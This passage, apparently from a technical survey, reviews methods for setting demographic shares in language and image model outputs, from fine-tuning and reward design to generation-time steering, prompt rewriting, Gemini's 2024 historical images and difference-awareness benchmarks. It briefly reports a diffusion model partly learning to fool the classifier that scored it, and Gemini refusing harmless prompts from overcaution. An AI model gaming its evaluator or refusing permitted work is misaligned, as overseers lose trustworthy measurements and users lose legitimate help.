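With equal gender targets, DPO had an error of exactly 0.500, the largest possible, for all four models in both countries, with no variation between occupations. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were producing only one gender. They attribute this to DPO being mode-seeking, meaning that it pushes a model toward one best response, while a target distribution requires several responses in fixed proportions.

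This explanation fits the results for workforce targets. Women are 21% of American software developers, so about 79% of the preferred answers for that job were "male". Preference training pushes such majorities close to 100%, and after DPO a model answered "female" 0% of the time, down from 8% before training.

The explanation fits equal targets less well, because half of the training pairs then prefer a man and half prefer a woman, and ideal preference training would leave the existing shares unchanged. Unstable training is a more likely cause. When Jiang and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO in their method and kept the KL loss, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an error of 0.50 on the British occupations but 0.10 on the American ones. They suspect that DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers so aggressively that it disrupts the token probabilities.

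### Answers improve, stories do not

People ask chatbots for stories more often than for the gender of a nurse, so Jiang and colleagues also prompted the models for a short story about a day in the life of someone with a given job. They used a larger language model to identify the main character's gender. For Qwen2.5-7B and the American occupations, the error against equal shares was 0.38 with steering tokens and 0.38 with a plain prompt, which corresponds to an average split of 88 to 12. Steering tokens did not consistently improve gender balance in the other models either.

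Jiang and colleagues suggest that the associations between gender and occupation learned in pretraining become harder to override as the text gets longer. The method did reduce the error for the mood of the stories, from 0.30 to 0.13 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But it has so far controlled gender much better in answers to a direct question than in the characters of a story.

### Assigning a target to each picture in a batch

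Image generators do not choose a person's gender with a single token, so developers must estimate the share of each gender from finished pictures. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) developed an early method for this, which they call distributional alignment.

Suppose the model generates ten pictures of engineers, eight showing men and two showing women, and the target is equal shares. A classifier estimates the probability that each picture shows a woman. The software then draws ten labels at random from the target distribution, perhaps five for men and five for women, and matches them to the pictures so that the classifier's probabilities need to change as little as possible. With that draw, the three pictures of men with the highest estimated probability of showing a woman would get the label "woman".

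The software averages the matching over all possible draws. If a picture gets the same label at least 80% of the time, that label becomes its training target. The loss ignores all other pictures. A picture's target depends on the rest of the batch, so the same man might stay as he is in one batch and become a woman in another. Further losses keep the faces realistic and keep each picture close to the one the original model would have made from the same noise.

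Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 67 percentage points to 23, or from a split of about 83/17 to 61/39. Training for gender alone did not reduce racial gaps, and training for race alone widened the gender gap to 74 points. When the loss covered combinations of gender and race, the gender gap fell to 16 points and racial gaps also fell sharply.

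The method also works with unequal targets. In another experiment, the target was 25% older people (roughly 40 and over) for every occupation. The share rose from an average of 20.2% to 24.8% and varied much less between occupations. The original model, for example, had shown only older people as senators.

The results depend on which part of the model is trained. When Shen and colleagues trained the part that removes noise from the image, the classifier labeled some faces as one gender when they looked like the other to the lead researcher. The model had partly learned to fool the classifier. They recommend training the part that interprets the prompt instead, because this makes the model more likely to change how it depicts a person overall, rather than small details that the classifier uses.

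### Comparing sets of pictures

PopAlign, which Li and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion XL in 2024, uses preference training to make the model favor sets of images with a fair mix of people over sets without one. The original model hardly ever drew a woman engineer unless the prompt asked for one, so it would almost never produce a preferred set by chance. Li and colleagues therefore used prompts such as "female engineer" and "Asian male engineer" to make the preferred sets, and an open prompt, which didn't specify gender or race, to make the others. During training, they captioned the images in both kinds of set with the open prompt.

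Comparing whole sets takes a lot of computation, so they derived an approximation that handles one picture at a time. It makes pictures from winning sets more likely and pictures from losing sets less likely. Single pictures are enough here because the winning and losing sets were made with different shares of each group. If women are 50% of the winning sets and 20% of equally large losing sets, 71% of the pictures of women come from winning sets, compared with 38% of the pictures of men.

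On 100 new prompts, the distance from equal gender shares fell from 0.417 to 0.184, equivalent to moving from a split of about 79/21 to 63/37. For race, it fell from 0.666 to 0.258. Simply fine-tuning the model on the winning pictures reduced the distances less (to 0.307 for gender and 0.471 for race), and the resulting pictures matched their prompts less well. When Li and colleagues asked people to compare sets of five pictures, the raters generally judged the PopAlign sets to be fairer and of similar quality.

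### Rewarding a set for the groups it contains

PopAlign's sets are fixed before training begins, so they do not reflect the model's progress. Reinforcement learning can use new pictures at every step. For Fair-GRPO, the training method that accompanies HoloFair, Chen and colleagues generate N pictures for a prompt and count how many show each group. A picture from a group that appears n times gets a reward based on

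log [(N − n) / n].

In a batch of eight men and two women, each woman gets a reward of +1.39 and each man −1.39. With five of each, both rewards are zero. Categories with more than two groups need an adjustment to make the rewards zero at equal shares. The method treats gender, age and race separately, so the balanced set of White men and Black women from the earlier example would still score perfectly on gender.

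Onoda and colleagues proposed a different set-based reward, MultiMaxPO, in July 2026. A fixed scorer rates how clearly each picture shows each group, from 0 to 1. For each group, the method takes the highest rating that any picture in the set received, then adds up these maxima. If every picture clearly belongs to one group, the reward is the number of groups that appear in the set.

The order of the two steps matters. If each picture's ratings sum to one, adding them up first would give every picture the same total, and a varied set would get the same reward as a uniform one.

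Onoda and colleagues prove that their reward favors equal shares. Let q_d be the probability that a picture shows group d. A set of k independent pictures contains nobody from that group with probability (1 − q_d)^k, so the expected number of groups in the set is

Σ [1 − (1 − q_d)^k].

For sets of one, this total is the sum of the shares, which is always 1, so every split gets the same reward. For larger sets, raising a group's share increases the total at a rate of k(1 − q_d)^(k−1), which is higher for rarer groups. Moving some probability from a common group to a rarer one therefore increases the total until all the shares are equal.

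The engineer example gives these expected rewards:

| Women among engineers | Sets of one | Sets of two | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.095 | 1.185 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.320 | 1.589 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.500 | 1.875 |

With sets of four, a model that shows 20% women gets a reward of about 1.59, and a balanced model gets 1.875. At the 80/20 split, a small increase in the share of women raises the reward 64 times as much as the same increase in the share of men would.

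Training also has to assign credit to individual pictures. In a set of three pictures of men and one of a woman, removing the woman's picture would lower the reward from 2 to 1, while removing any one of the others would change nothing. The woman's picture therefore gets the credit, and training makes similar pictures more likely. In practice, the model makes 16 pictures per prompt, and the software averages such comparisons over many smaller sets drawn from them. Because of the usual KL penalty, the optimum is slightly short of equal shares.

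### Results on 200 occupations

Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts for "a photo of the face of a person" in various styles and settings, then tested it on 200 occupations. The table shows the Fairness Score for five racial categories from each of the three evaluators introduced earlier. Only CLIP supplied the training reward. The table also includes Weak Guidance, which changes how a model generates pictures without retraining it.

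| Method | CLIP | Vision-language model | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Each picture scored alone | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Reward based on counts | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Scoring each picture alone made almost no difference, as expected from the proof. MultiMaxPO did best with all three evaluators. Its lead over Weak Guidance was small, but Weak Guidance made the pictures match their prompts less well, while MultiMaxPO slightly improved both the match and the standard measures of image quality. MultiMaxPO also did best on the ten combinations of race and gender, where the FairFace score rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

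The reason the count-based reward did so much worse is less clear. Onoda and colleagues point out that it assigns every picture to a single group, and that a group with no pictures in the batch gets no credit. MultiMaxPO can still reward whichever picture comes closest to the missing group. But two versions of the count method that used partial ratings did no better than the original, so this can't be the whole explanation.

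According to FairFace, the share of people labeled White fell from 57% to 27%, and the share labeled Black rose from 3% to 8%, still far below the target of 20%. These shares pool all the occupations, and the results for individual prompts are much weaker. All five categories appeared in only 19% of the 16-picture batches, up from 9% for the base model. If every occupation had the model's overall shares, about 65% of batches would include all five. Much of the association between race and occupation therefore remains, although the overall mix is far more balanced.

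### Transfer to other prompts

MultiMaxPO's training prompts did not mention occupations, so its results for race are evidence that a correction can carry over to new subjects. For gender, the outcome depended on the model's existing skew. Before Onoda and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with the method, it produced 91% women for the neutral training prompts but 65% men for the occupation prompts. Training therefore pushed the model toward men, which was the wrong direction for occupations. The share of men for the occupation prompts stayed at 65% with MultiMaxPO and rose to 71% with the reward based on counts.

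Training on 200 other occupations worked better, raising the FairFace score for gender from 0.71 to 0.80. A developer therefore needs training prompts that are skewed in the same direction as those in actual use. Mixing prompts with opposite skews might also help, because the model would have to learn a correction that depends on the prompt.

Changes in wording weaken the effect too. MultiMaxPO's FairFace score for race was 0.77 on the standard prompts, which ask for "a photo of the face of" someone with a given occupation. It was 0.45 when the prompts asked for "a professional headshot of" someone with the same occupation, though the base model also did worse with that wording, scoring 0.33. Shen and colleagues saw a similar decline with prompts taken from real captions, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." Training reduced the gender gap on these prompts from 60 to 32 points,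 and racial gaps changed less.

Corrections can also carry over unevenly to related subjects. When asked for a painting of a woman, Shen and colleagues' model produced more Asian women than before, but no more Black or Indian women. They later added sports, personal descriptions and more varied occupation prompts to the training data, and the gaps narrowed for all of these. Training on the kinds of prompts people will use seems to be the most reliable remedy.

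### What the developer still has to specify

All these methods take the list of groups as given. Shen and colleagues found that their classifiers could not reliably separate some racial categories, so they put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one class. A model could meet the target for that class with images of White people alone, as with the merged category in HoloFair. The list can be longer, but each added group needs a reliable scorer.

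The model must also be able to produce the group. MultiMaxPO can only reward groups that already appear in the model's pictures, so it would never add an engineer in a wheelchair if none appeared during training. PopAlign can add groups missing from the response to an open prompt, as long as the model draws them when a prompt names them. Neither method checks whether the model depicts every group equally well.

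The methods differ in how directly a developer can state the target. Jiang and colleagues' KL loss and Shen and colleagues' matching procedure accept any percentages. MultiMaxPO's optimum is equal shares unless the developer gives some groups more weight, and the weights needed for a given target depend on the size of the set. To make 20% women and 80% men the optimum, men would need four times the weight of women with sets of two, but 64 times with sets of four. Onoda and colleagues tried unequal weights only in a simulation without pictures.

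The developer also has to decide which prompts should have a target. This is easy when the prompt names a group. In Li and colleagues' test of such prompts, the pictures showed the requested gender and race 98.0% of the time after PopAlign training, compared with 99.8% before. The decision is harder when the prompt implies a group without naming it. Li and colleagues treat every prompt that does not mention gender or ethnicity as open, but they acknowledge that this fails for "the president of the United States in the 1800s", and they left such prompts out of their experiments. Onoda and colleagues also say that equal shares do not suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. None of these training objectives can detect such prompts, so the developer has to identify them separately.

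## Steering a model while it generates

A developer can also intervene each time a model makes a picture, without changing the model's parameters. This approach, called generation-time steering, makes it easy to set a target share for each group, because the software chooses which group each picture should show.

### Draw a group, then push

A common method draws a group at random from the target distribution for each open prompt, then pushes the model's internal signals toward that group during generation. If the target is 50% women, the draw is a coin flip. The draw sets each group's share of the outputs, and the model learns nothing about fairness. Jiang and colleagues' steering tokens also fix the group before the answer, but the model learns the probabilities in training.

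The coin flip is the same for every prompt, so the developer doesn't need to know the base model's shares, as someone setting a reward would. But the push has to work. Suppose it succeeds a fraction s of the time and otherwise leaves the picture as it would have been. With a target share t and a base share p₀, the result is

s·t + (1 − s)·p₀.

In the running example, if s is 0.8 and the target is 50%, women make up 44% of the engineers and 58% of the nurses. The gap between the two jobs shrinks from 70 percentage points to 14, and the remaining gap comes entirely from failed pushes.

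Researchers have intervened at three points in the image generation process. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called an embedding. Cross-attention layers pass information from the embedding to each part of the picture, and the network then predicts the noise to remove.

### Adjusting the text embedding

Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, change the embedding repeatedly while the picture takes shape. Their method, Text Embedding Steering, takes an open prompt and a target group. At each of the 16 steps between 10% and 50% of the way through denoising, the software estimates what the finished picture would look like and has CLIP compare the estimate with three texts: the target group ("a male person"), the opposite group and the original prompt. If s_a, s_b and s_p are the three similarities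 and Δ is the change to the embedding so far, the loss is

−λ₁ log [exp(s_a/τ) / (exp(s_a/τ) + exp(s_b/τ))] + λ₂(1 − s_p) + γ‖Δ‖².

The first term rewards resemblance to the target group over the other group, and τ controls how sharply it does so. The second keeps the picture close to the prompt, and the third keeps the embedding from drifting too far. The software adjusts Δ to lower the loss, and the next denoising step uses the new embedding.

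Kim and colleagues use a quota instead of choosing each picture's gender at random. They make a quick preview of each picture, rank the previews by CLIP's scores for how male or female they look, and assign half to each gender. This avoids chance imbalances and probably means the pictures need less steering, but it requires a batch of pictures.

The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1, generating 100 pictures for each of six occupations. A FairFace classifier, which played no part in the steering, labelled the pictures by gender and race. An imbalance score, which is lower when the shares are more equal, fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for three racial categories. The best competing method reached 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race. In another test, a single early adjustment lowered the gender score only from 0.82 to 0.81, so most of the improvement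 comes from the repeated corrections.

The pictures fit their prompts about as well with steering as without it. The CLIP-based score was 29.90 without steering, 30.08 with gender steering and 29.49 with race steering. Leaving out the terms for the prompt and for drift lowered the score to 28.68. Kim and colleagues also report more realistic pictures, but they measured realism as closeness to photographs in FairFace, a dataset balanced by race and gender. Balancing the pictures could therefore have improved the realism score without making any of them more realistic.

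The cost is high. One picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2, and memory use nearly tripled.

### Steering the cross-attention

Calculating the push in advance takes less computation. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) starts from 126 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach". It calculates a steering vector for each gender, layer and denoising step from the model's cross-attention signals for these pairs. In the simplest version, the software adds the selected group's vector to the signal at every position in the picture.

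Gaintseva and colleagues report two failure modes of this simple steering:

- It ignores what the user asked for. A push strong enough to overcome a stereotype can also turn "a male nurse" into a woman.
- It can produce mixed features. The signal for "a nurse" already points toward a woman, so adding a push toward a man may give an ambiguous face.

To prevent mixed features, EquiSteer erases the existing gender signal before adding the new one. If h is the signal at one position and s the vector for the drawn group, the new signal is

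(I − UUᵀ)h + αs.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the steering vectors of all the groups, and multiplying h by I − UUᵀ removes the part of h that lies along those directions. The strength α is the average response the researchers measured for prompts naming the group, so the picture should look about as male or female as it would if the user had asked for a man or a woman.

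To protect explicit requests, the software checks the signal once, at the first denoising step. If the signal toward any group is stronger than a threshold, the software assumes the prompt names that group and doesn't steer. The threshold is halfway between the signal's average strength for open prompts and its average strength for prompts that name the group.

The researchers added the parts one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows how far the gender split was from 50%, in percentage points, averaged over eight occupations. The ideal is 0 for open prompts and 50 for prompts that request a gender, because every picture should then show that gender.

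| Version | Open prompts | Prompts naming a man | Prompts naming a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector | 16.5 | 37.9 | 48.1 |
| Erasing, then adding | 9.5 | 23.0 | 39.4 |
| The same, with the check | 5.1 | 49.5 | 49.2 |

Erasing improves the balance but makes the model worse at following explicit requests, and the check corrects this. FairDiffusion, an older steering method, has no such check. When the prompt asked for a man, it generated one only 47% of the time.

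Without steering, the distance for open prompts was 40.3 points. EquiSteer raised the share of women among CEOs from 3% to 48% and the share of men among nurses from under 1% to 43%, but the share of women among technicians reached only 37.5%. On two newer models, the average distance fell from 38.1 to 7.5 points for SDXL and from 47.3 to 9.7 points for SANA.

EquiSteer did less well in another experiment in the same paper, where the researchers repeated the test with 100 pictures per occupation instead of 1,000 to see how much the threshold matters. At the normal threshold, the distance was 25.3 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.0 for SDXL and 15.3 for SANA. With 100 pictures, even a perfectly balanced model would be about 4 points off by chance, but that cannot explain Stable Diffusion 1.5's rise from 5.1 to 25.3. EquiSteer clearly reduces the skew, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

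The check may contribute to the problem because it measures how strongly the signal points toward a gender, and a stereotype can produce such a signal just as an explicit word can. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that the check sometimes blocks steering for open prompts. Doubling the threshold on SANA reduced the distance to 6.5 points, but prompts for a man then produced men only 55.5% of the time. Gaintseva and colleagues did not test prompts that imply a group without naming it, such as Li and colleagues' example of an American president in the 1800s.

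EquiSteer does little harm to image quality in general use. On 30,000 ordinary captions, the score for how well images fit the prompt went from 26.42 to 26.63 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 26.93 to 26.77 on SANA, with similarly small changes in realism. These results are weaker evidence about the quality of the steered pictures themselves, because many such captions mention no person or already state a gender.

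Steering also worked fairly well with new wording, which had weakened the trained corrections of Onoda and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues. With longer prompts that described a scene, it reduced the distance on SDXL from 33.3 to 12.0 points without recalibration.

### Guiding the noise and keeping a record

Choosing the gender in each picture by coin flip gives the right balance on average, but small sets are often uneven. With a 50% target, about a third of ten-picture sets will have at least seven pictures of the same gender. If steering toward one group fails more often than steering toward the other, the average will be off too.

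*FairGen*, which Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues presented at a language-processing conference in 2025, replaces the coin flip with a record of past outputs. The software groups similar prompts and stores the share of each gender generated so far in each group. If the pictures of programmers have mostly shown men, it steers the next one toward a woman. Suppose steering toward a man always works and steering toward a woman works 80% of the time. A coin flip would then produce 40% women, while FairGen would aim for a woman in 62.5% of pictures and so reach 50%. This works only if the software correctly labels the gender shown in past pictures.

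The push itself acts on the predicted noise. For the prompt "A computer programmer works hard in office", a language model writes one version with a male programmer and one with a female programmer. The image model predicts the noise for all three prompts, and the software combines the predictions:

γ · ε(original) + (1 − γ) · d · [ε(male version) − ε(female version)].

Here ε is the predicted noise, γ balances the user's prompt against the push, and d is +1 to steer toward a man or −1 to steer toward a woman. The difference in brackets isolates the effect of gender in this scene, so the steering direction changes with the prompt, whereas EquiSteer's vectors are fixed.

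The software applies the push only in the middle quarter of the denoising steps. Later steps largely undid a push in the first quarter, and a push in the last quarter made the pictures match their prompts less closely.

The researchers tested *FairGen* on a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, half of them held out for testing, covering scenes from fields such as health care, finance and sport. The published bias scores are larger than the paper's formula allows, so only comparisons between them are useful. The gender bias score fell by 63% to 82% on three versions of Stable Diffusion, with little change in fit to the prompt. When the method had to balance gender, race and age together, the bias score fell by only 15% on Stable Diffusion 2, 13% on SDXL and 46% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On SDXL, the score for fit to the prompt also dropped from 0.296 to 0.257.

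The method can be used with other targets without new training. Across six targets from 0% to 100% men, its bias score was lower on average than fine-tuning's and varied less from target to target. The record's main drawback is privacy, because the system has to store a numerical representation of what users asked for.

### Several people in one picture

If the prompt is "a group of nurses" and the software randomly picks one demographic group for the whole picture, it steers every nurse toward that group. Half the pictures may then show only women and the other half only men. The overall shares match the target exactly, but no picture includes both women and men.

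Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested their earlier method, Embedding Arithmetic, which shifts the text embedding for the whole scene. On FLUX.1-dev, it made the overall racial shares much more equal but reduced variety within pictures. Their entropy score for that variety, which runs from 0 (everyone belongs to the same combination of race and gender) to 1 (as mixed as possible), fell from 0.52 without steering to 0.29 with it.

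Their new method steers each person separately. The model runs normally for the first 4 of 21 denoising steps. A small detector then reads the model's attention signals, which already show roughly where each person will be, and outlines everyone it finds. The software draws one of eight combinations of race and gender for each person. For the next six steps, it runs the model once with the original prompt and once more per person, with the embedding shifted toward that person's group. If v is the model's normal prediction, vᵢ the prediction for person i, and Mᵢ a mask that is 1 inside that person's outline and 0 elsewhere, the picture follows

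v + λ Σ (vᵢ − v) · Mᵢ,

where λ sets the strength. The remaining steps run normally and blend the people into the scene.

Across 30 occupations and groups of two to four people, the variety score rose to 0.79 on FLUX.1-dev and from 0.55 to 0.83 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On FLUX.1-dev, the largest difference between any racial category's overall share and 25% fell from 56 to 22 percentage points, but the gender split only moved from roughly 80/20 to 75/25. The software chose each gender as its target equally often, so many of its attempts to steer toward the rarer one must have failed.

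Sixty-five people also compared pairs of pictures. They judged the individually steered picture more diverse than the unsteered one 88.5% of the time, and had no clear preference between the two overall.

Steering is harder in crowded pictures. In a separate test on FLUX.1-dev, people had the race assigned to them 84% of the time in pictures of two, but 64% in pictures of four, partly because the detector outlined overlapping people less accurately. Generation took 1.6 to 2.2 times as long as normal. The method also has no check for explicit requests, so it would change the gender of some of the people in a picture of "four male doctors". EquiSteer has such a check, but it covers the whole picture, so naming one person's gender can stop it from steering anyone else.

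### What else the push changes

A steering direction meant to represent a demographic group can also encode other attributes. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods on the prompt "face of successful man with his house". The methods made the men more racially varied but also gave some groups poorer or more dilapidated homes. An evaluation that counted only the men's races would show an improvement and miss the new stereotype.

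Park and colleagues call the problem attribute entanglement. To limit it, they train a small additional module for each group while leaving the image model unchanged. During training, they use outlines of the people to make the module act on the person and to penalize any effect on the background. Once trained, the module works without outlines, and the software picks the group at random as usual. This protects the house, but it would not prevent a stereotyped portrayal of the man himself.

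Similar side effects occur in language models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behavior affected others, using 67 behaviors and three models. Side effects were common, and often steering one behavior changed a second but steering the second did not change the first. These effects could largely be predicted from the unsteered model's internal signals, which would let a developer look for likely problems before using a steering vector.

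Steering also depends on how the model already depicts the group. EquiSteer's vectors come from prompts that name a group, so a vector for disabled people would probably add the wheelchairs that models draw when asked for a disabled person. But unlike MultiMaxPO, steering could make a model show engineers in wheelchairs even if it never does so for an open prompt, provided it can draw them on request. Gaintseva and colleagues found that EquiSteer's check could recognize prompts for a man in a wheelchair, but they did not test steering toward disability.

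### Steering or retraining?

Steering avoids retraining the image model but makes every picture slower to generate. In *FairGen*'s comparison on Stable Diffusion 2, fine-tuning took 43.5 hours, and generating the test pictures then took 12.5 hours. *FairGen* took 14.9 hours to generate the same pictures, so fine-tuning would take less total time after about 18 such runs. That comparison leaves out the time spent training the language model that writes *FairGen*'s prompts. Text Embedding Steering adds 34 seconds per picture, which would add up to 43.5 hours after about 4,600 pictures. A popular service would generate that many quickly, though the figure is only a rough guide because the two papers used different setups.

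Neither steering nor fine-tuning is clearly better for image quality. Weak Guidance made images match their prompts less well in Onoda and colleagues' tests, but in *FairGen*'s tests, fine-tuning usually reduced prompt fit more than steering did.

Steering is much easier to change than fine-tuning, which usually requires a new round of training for each new target. A developer can set a different steering target for each request, or switch steering off for a historical scene, without changing the model.

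All these methods need access to the model's internals, such as its embeddings, attention layers or noise predictions. The company running a closed image service can use these methods, but its customers can choose the target only if the company offers it as a setting. Otherwise, customers who want different shares of each group have to add group words to their prompts.

Steering code is separate from a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the code and get the original skew back. Fine-tuning puts the correction into the weights, so a user would have to train it away or find an uncorrected copy. A developer who wants the correction to remain after a public release therefore has a reason to fine-tune, even where steering gives better demographic shares.

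## Specifying fairness in words: rewritten prompts, instructions and principles

Software can also change who appears in a picture by rewriting the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. If a user types "an engineer" and the service sends "a woman engineer", the image model will almost always draw a woman, as Seshadri and colleagues' test showed. Writing a general instruction that adds the right group words to the right prompts is harder.

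### Rewriting the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI began correcting DALL·E 2's images whenever a prompt described a person without stating race or gender. Users soon found signs that the service was adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts.

For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite each vague request as a detailed description before sending it to the image model. The image model tended to depict people as White, young and female by default, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to specify more varied people when the user had not described them.

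Early versions rewrote too much. They changed details that users had given, added people to scenes that needed none, and gave human traits to nonhuman things. A word describing one person's group could also change how another person looked. In a picture of a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, while describing him as African had no such effect on her.

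OpenAI scored several versions on how well the rewritten prompts matched its guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. These scores are only meaningful relative to each other. OpenAI knew that a second rewrite would follow its guidelines more closely, but it released the version that scored 64.0 because the extra step would have made the service slower and more complex.

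OpenAI also acknowledged that the resulting mix of people might not match the population of any particular culture or region. The instruction was to produce variety, which is much easier to write down than a target share for each group.

Later research systems keep this design but give the language model more information, such as demographic statistics or historical facts. Outsiders can rarely check how a commercial service rewrites prompts, because the rewriting happens before the image model receives them.

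### Gemini's historical pictures

Google added a feature for generating images of people to its Gemini app in February 2024 and paused it within about three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were angry about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent images, sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, since its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog, he wrote, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular culture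 or period should produce exactly what the user asked for.

Raghavan blamed tuning for variety that failed to account for prompts where the images clearly should not show a range, and a model that had gradually become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group. In a note to staff reported by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines and more thorough testing.

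The statement leaves unclear whether the tuning changed the image model itself or the instructions for rewriting prompts. Either way, a rule for open prompts could fail on historical ones. A request for a Viking names no race, so software that checks only for group words will treat it like a request for someone walking a dog. Adding variety to pictures of engineers moves a skewed model toward a chosen target, but the base model's skew is roughly accurate for Vikings, so the same correction makes the picture wrong.

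A developer could add exceptions for Vikings and German soldiers, but no list would cover every historical or cultural setting. So the software has to infer from context whether the prompt leaves open which demographic group to depict.

### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this problem on 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia passages to label which groups were present and which was largest. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

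The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of the participants' faces. They then repeated each request, adding either a request for people "from diverse racial groups" or a statement that anyone could have the role irrespective of skin color or race. They labeled the faces with the FairFace classifier and scored each picture on how many of seven racial categories it correctly included or left out. The table shows the results for DALL·E 3, with the average surplus of racial categories calculated from the published scores.

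| Prompt | Categories correctly shown or omitted | Surplus categories per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| "Irrespective of skin color" | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse racial groups", with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of skin color", with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both additions reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Averaged over the two additions, DALL·E 3 showed a greater variety of races than before in 55% of cases, and the picture became less accurate in nearly two-thirds of those cases.

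The pictures were far from accurate even without a diversity instruction, so the instructions worsened an existing problem. Some of the surplus is probably classifier error, because a single mislabeled face in a group adds a category that is not there. The change from the plain prompt is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

In the last two rows, a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and added what it found to the prompt. Accuracy was higher than with the plain prompt. This test favors the method, since the passages and the answers came from the same source through the same search procedure. It also covers only historical events. A rewriter that always suppressed variety would do well on it, so Wan and colleagues would also need to show that the method still varies the people in pictures of engineers.

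Asking the language model to think step by step restored accuracy for race to about the level of the plain prompt, but it was less reliable for gender. Sometimes the model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, then planned ways to change this because the instruction asked for diversity.

Retrieval also requires a record that contains the answer. *Synthetic History* (2025), a later benchmark, covers everyday activities in broad historical periods. It could not establish real demographics for all of them, so it used a language model's estimates, which it describes as a coarse approximation that inherits the model's biases.

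### Knowing when groups differ

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites Gemini's pictures as one example of a wider fault in language models. It defines "difference awareness" as the ability to treat groups differently where facts or context require it. In 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks it reviews, the standard is equal treatment, so a model could do well on them by ignoring group differences.

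Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets concern facts. One question describes a clothing store that bans headwear and asks which item it could refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four sets concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume contest.

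The difference awareness score is the fraction of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group. A second score, contextual awareness, penalizes unnecessary distinctions:

contextual awareness = A / (A + U),

where A is the number of correct distinctions and U the number of questions on which the model distinguished between groups that it should have treated alike. A model that always makes a distinction, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

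Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, where 1 is perfect, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new test. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Four published debiasing prompts, tested on three of the larger models, lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, once told to be unbiased, that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

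Two years later, this trade-off persists in newer models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, used the four sets about values to test ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models default to equal treatment because it is simpler than working out whether a difference matters. In their remedy, the model first states whether group membership is relevant, then answers the question.

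This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the two-step method often went too far. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on questions about whether to make a special effort to bring Black or White Americans into a given occupation. The right-hand column is calculated from the published overall accuracy.

| Method | Correct when the groups should be treated differently | Correct when they should be treated alike |
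|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 77% | 44% |
| Asked again to be "unbiased" and avoid stereotypes | 5% | 100% |
| Two steps | 90% | 14% |
| Two steps, with the correct first answer supplied | 92% | 80% |

Asking a question twice can change the answer, so the wording may not explain the whole drop to 5%. The model had distinguished between groups too often, and it then stopped making any of the distinctions it shouldn't make, but also almost all of those it should. The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Luna could act on the right principle when the researchers supplied it, but had trouble choosing the principle itself. On its own, it decided that group membership mattered in 97% of these questions, when the correct figure was 50%.

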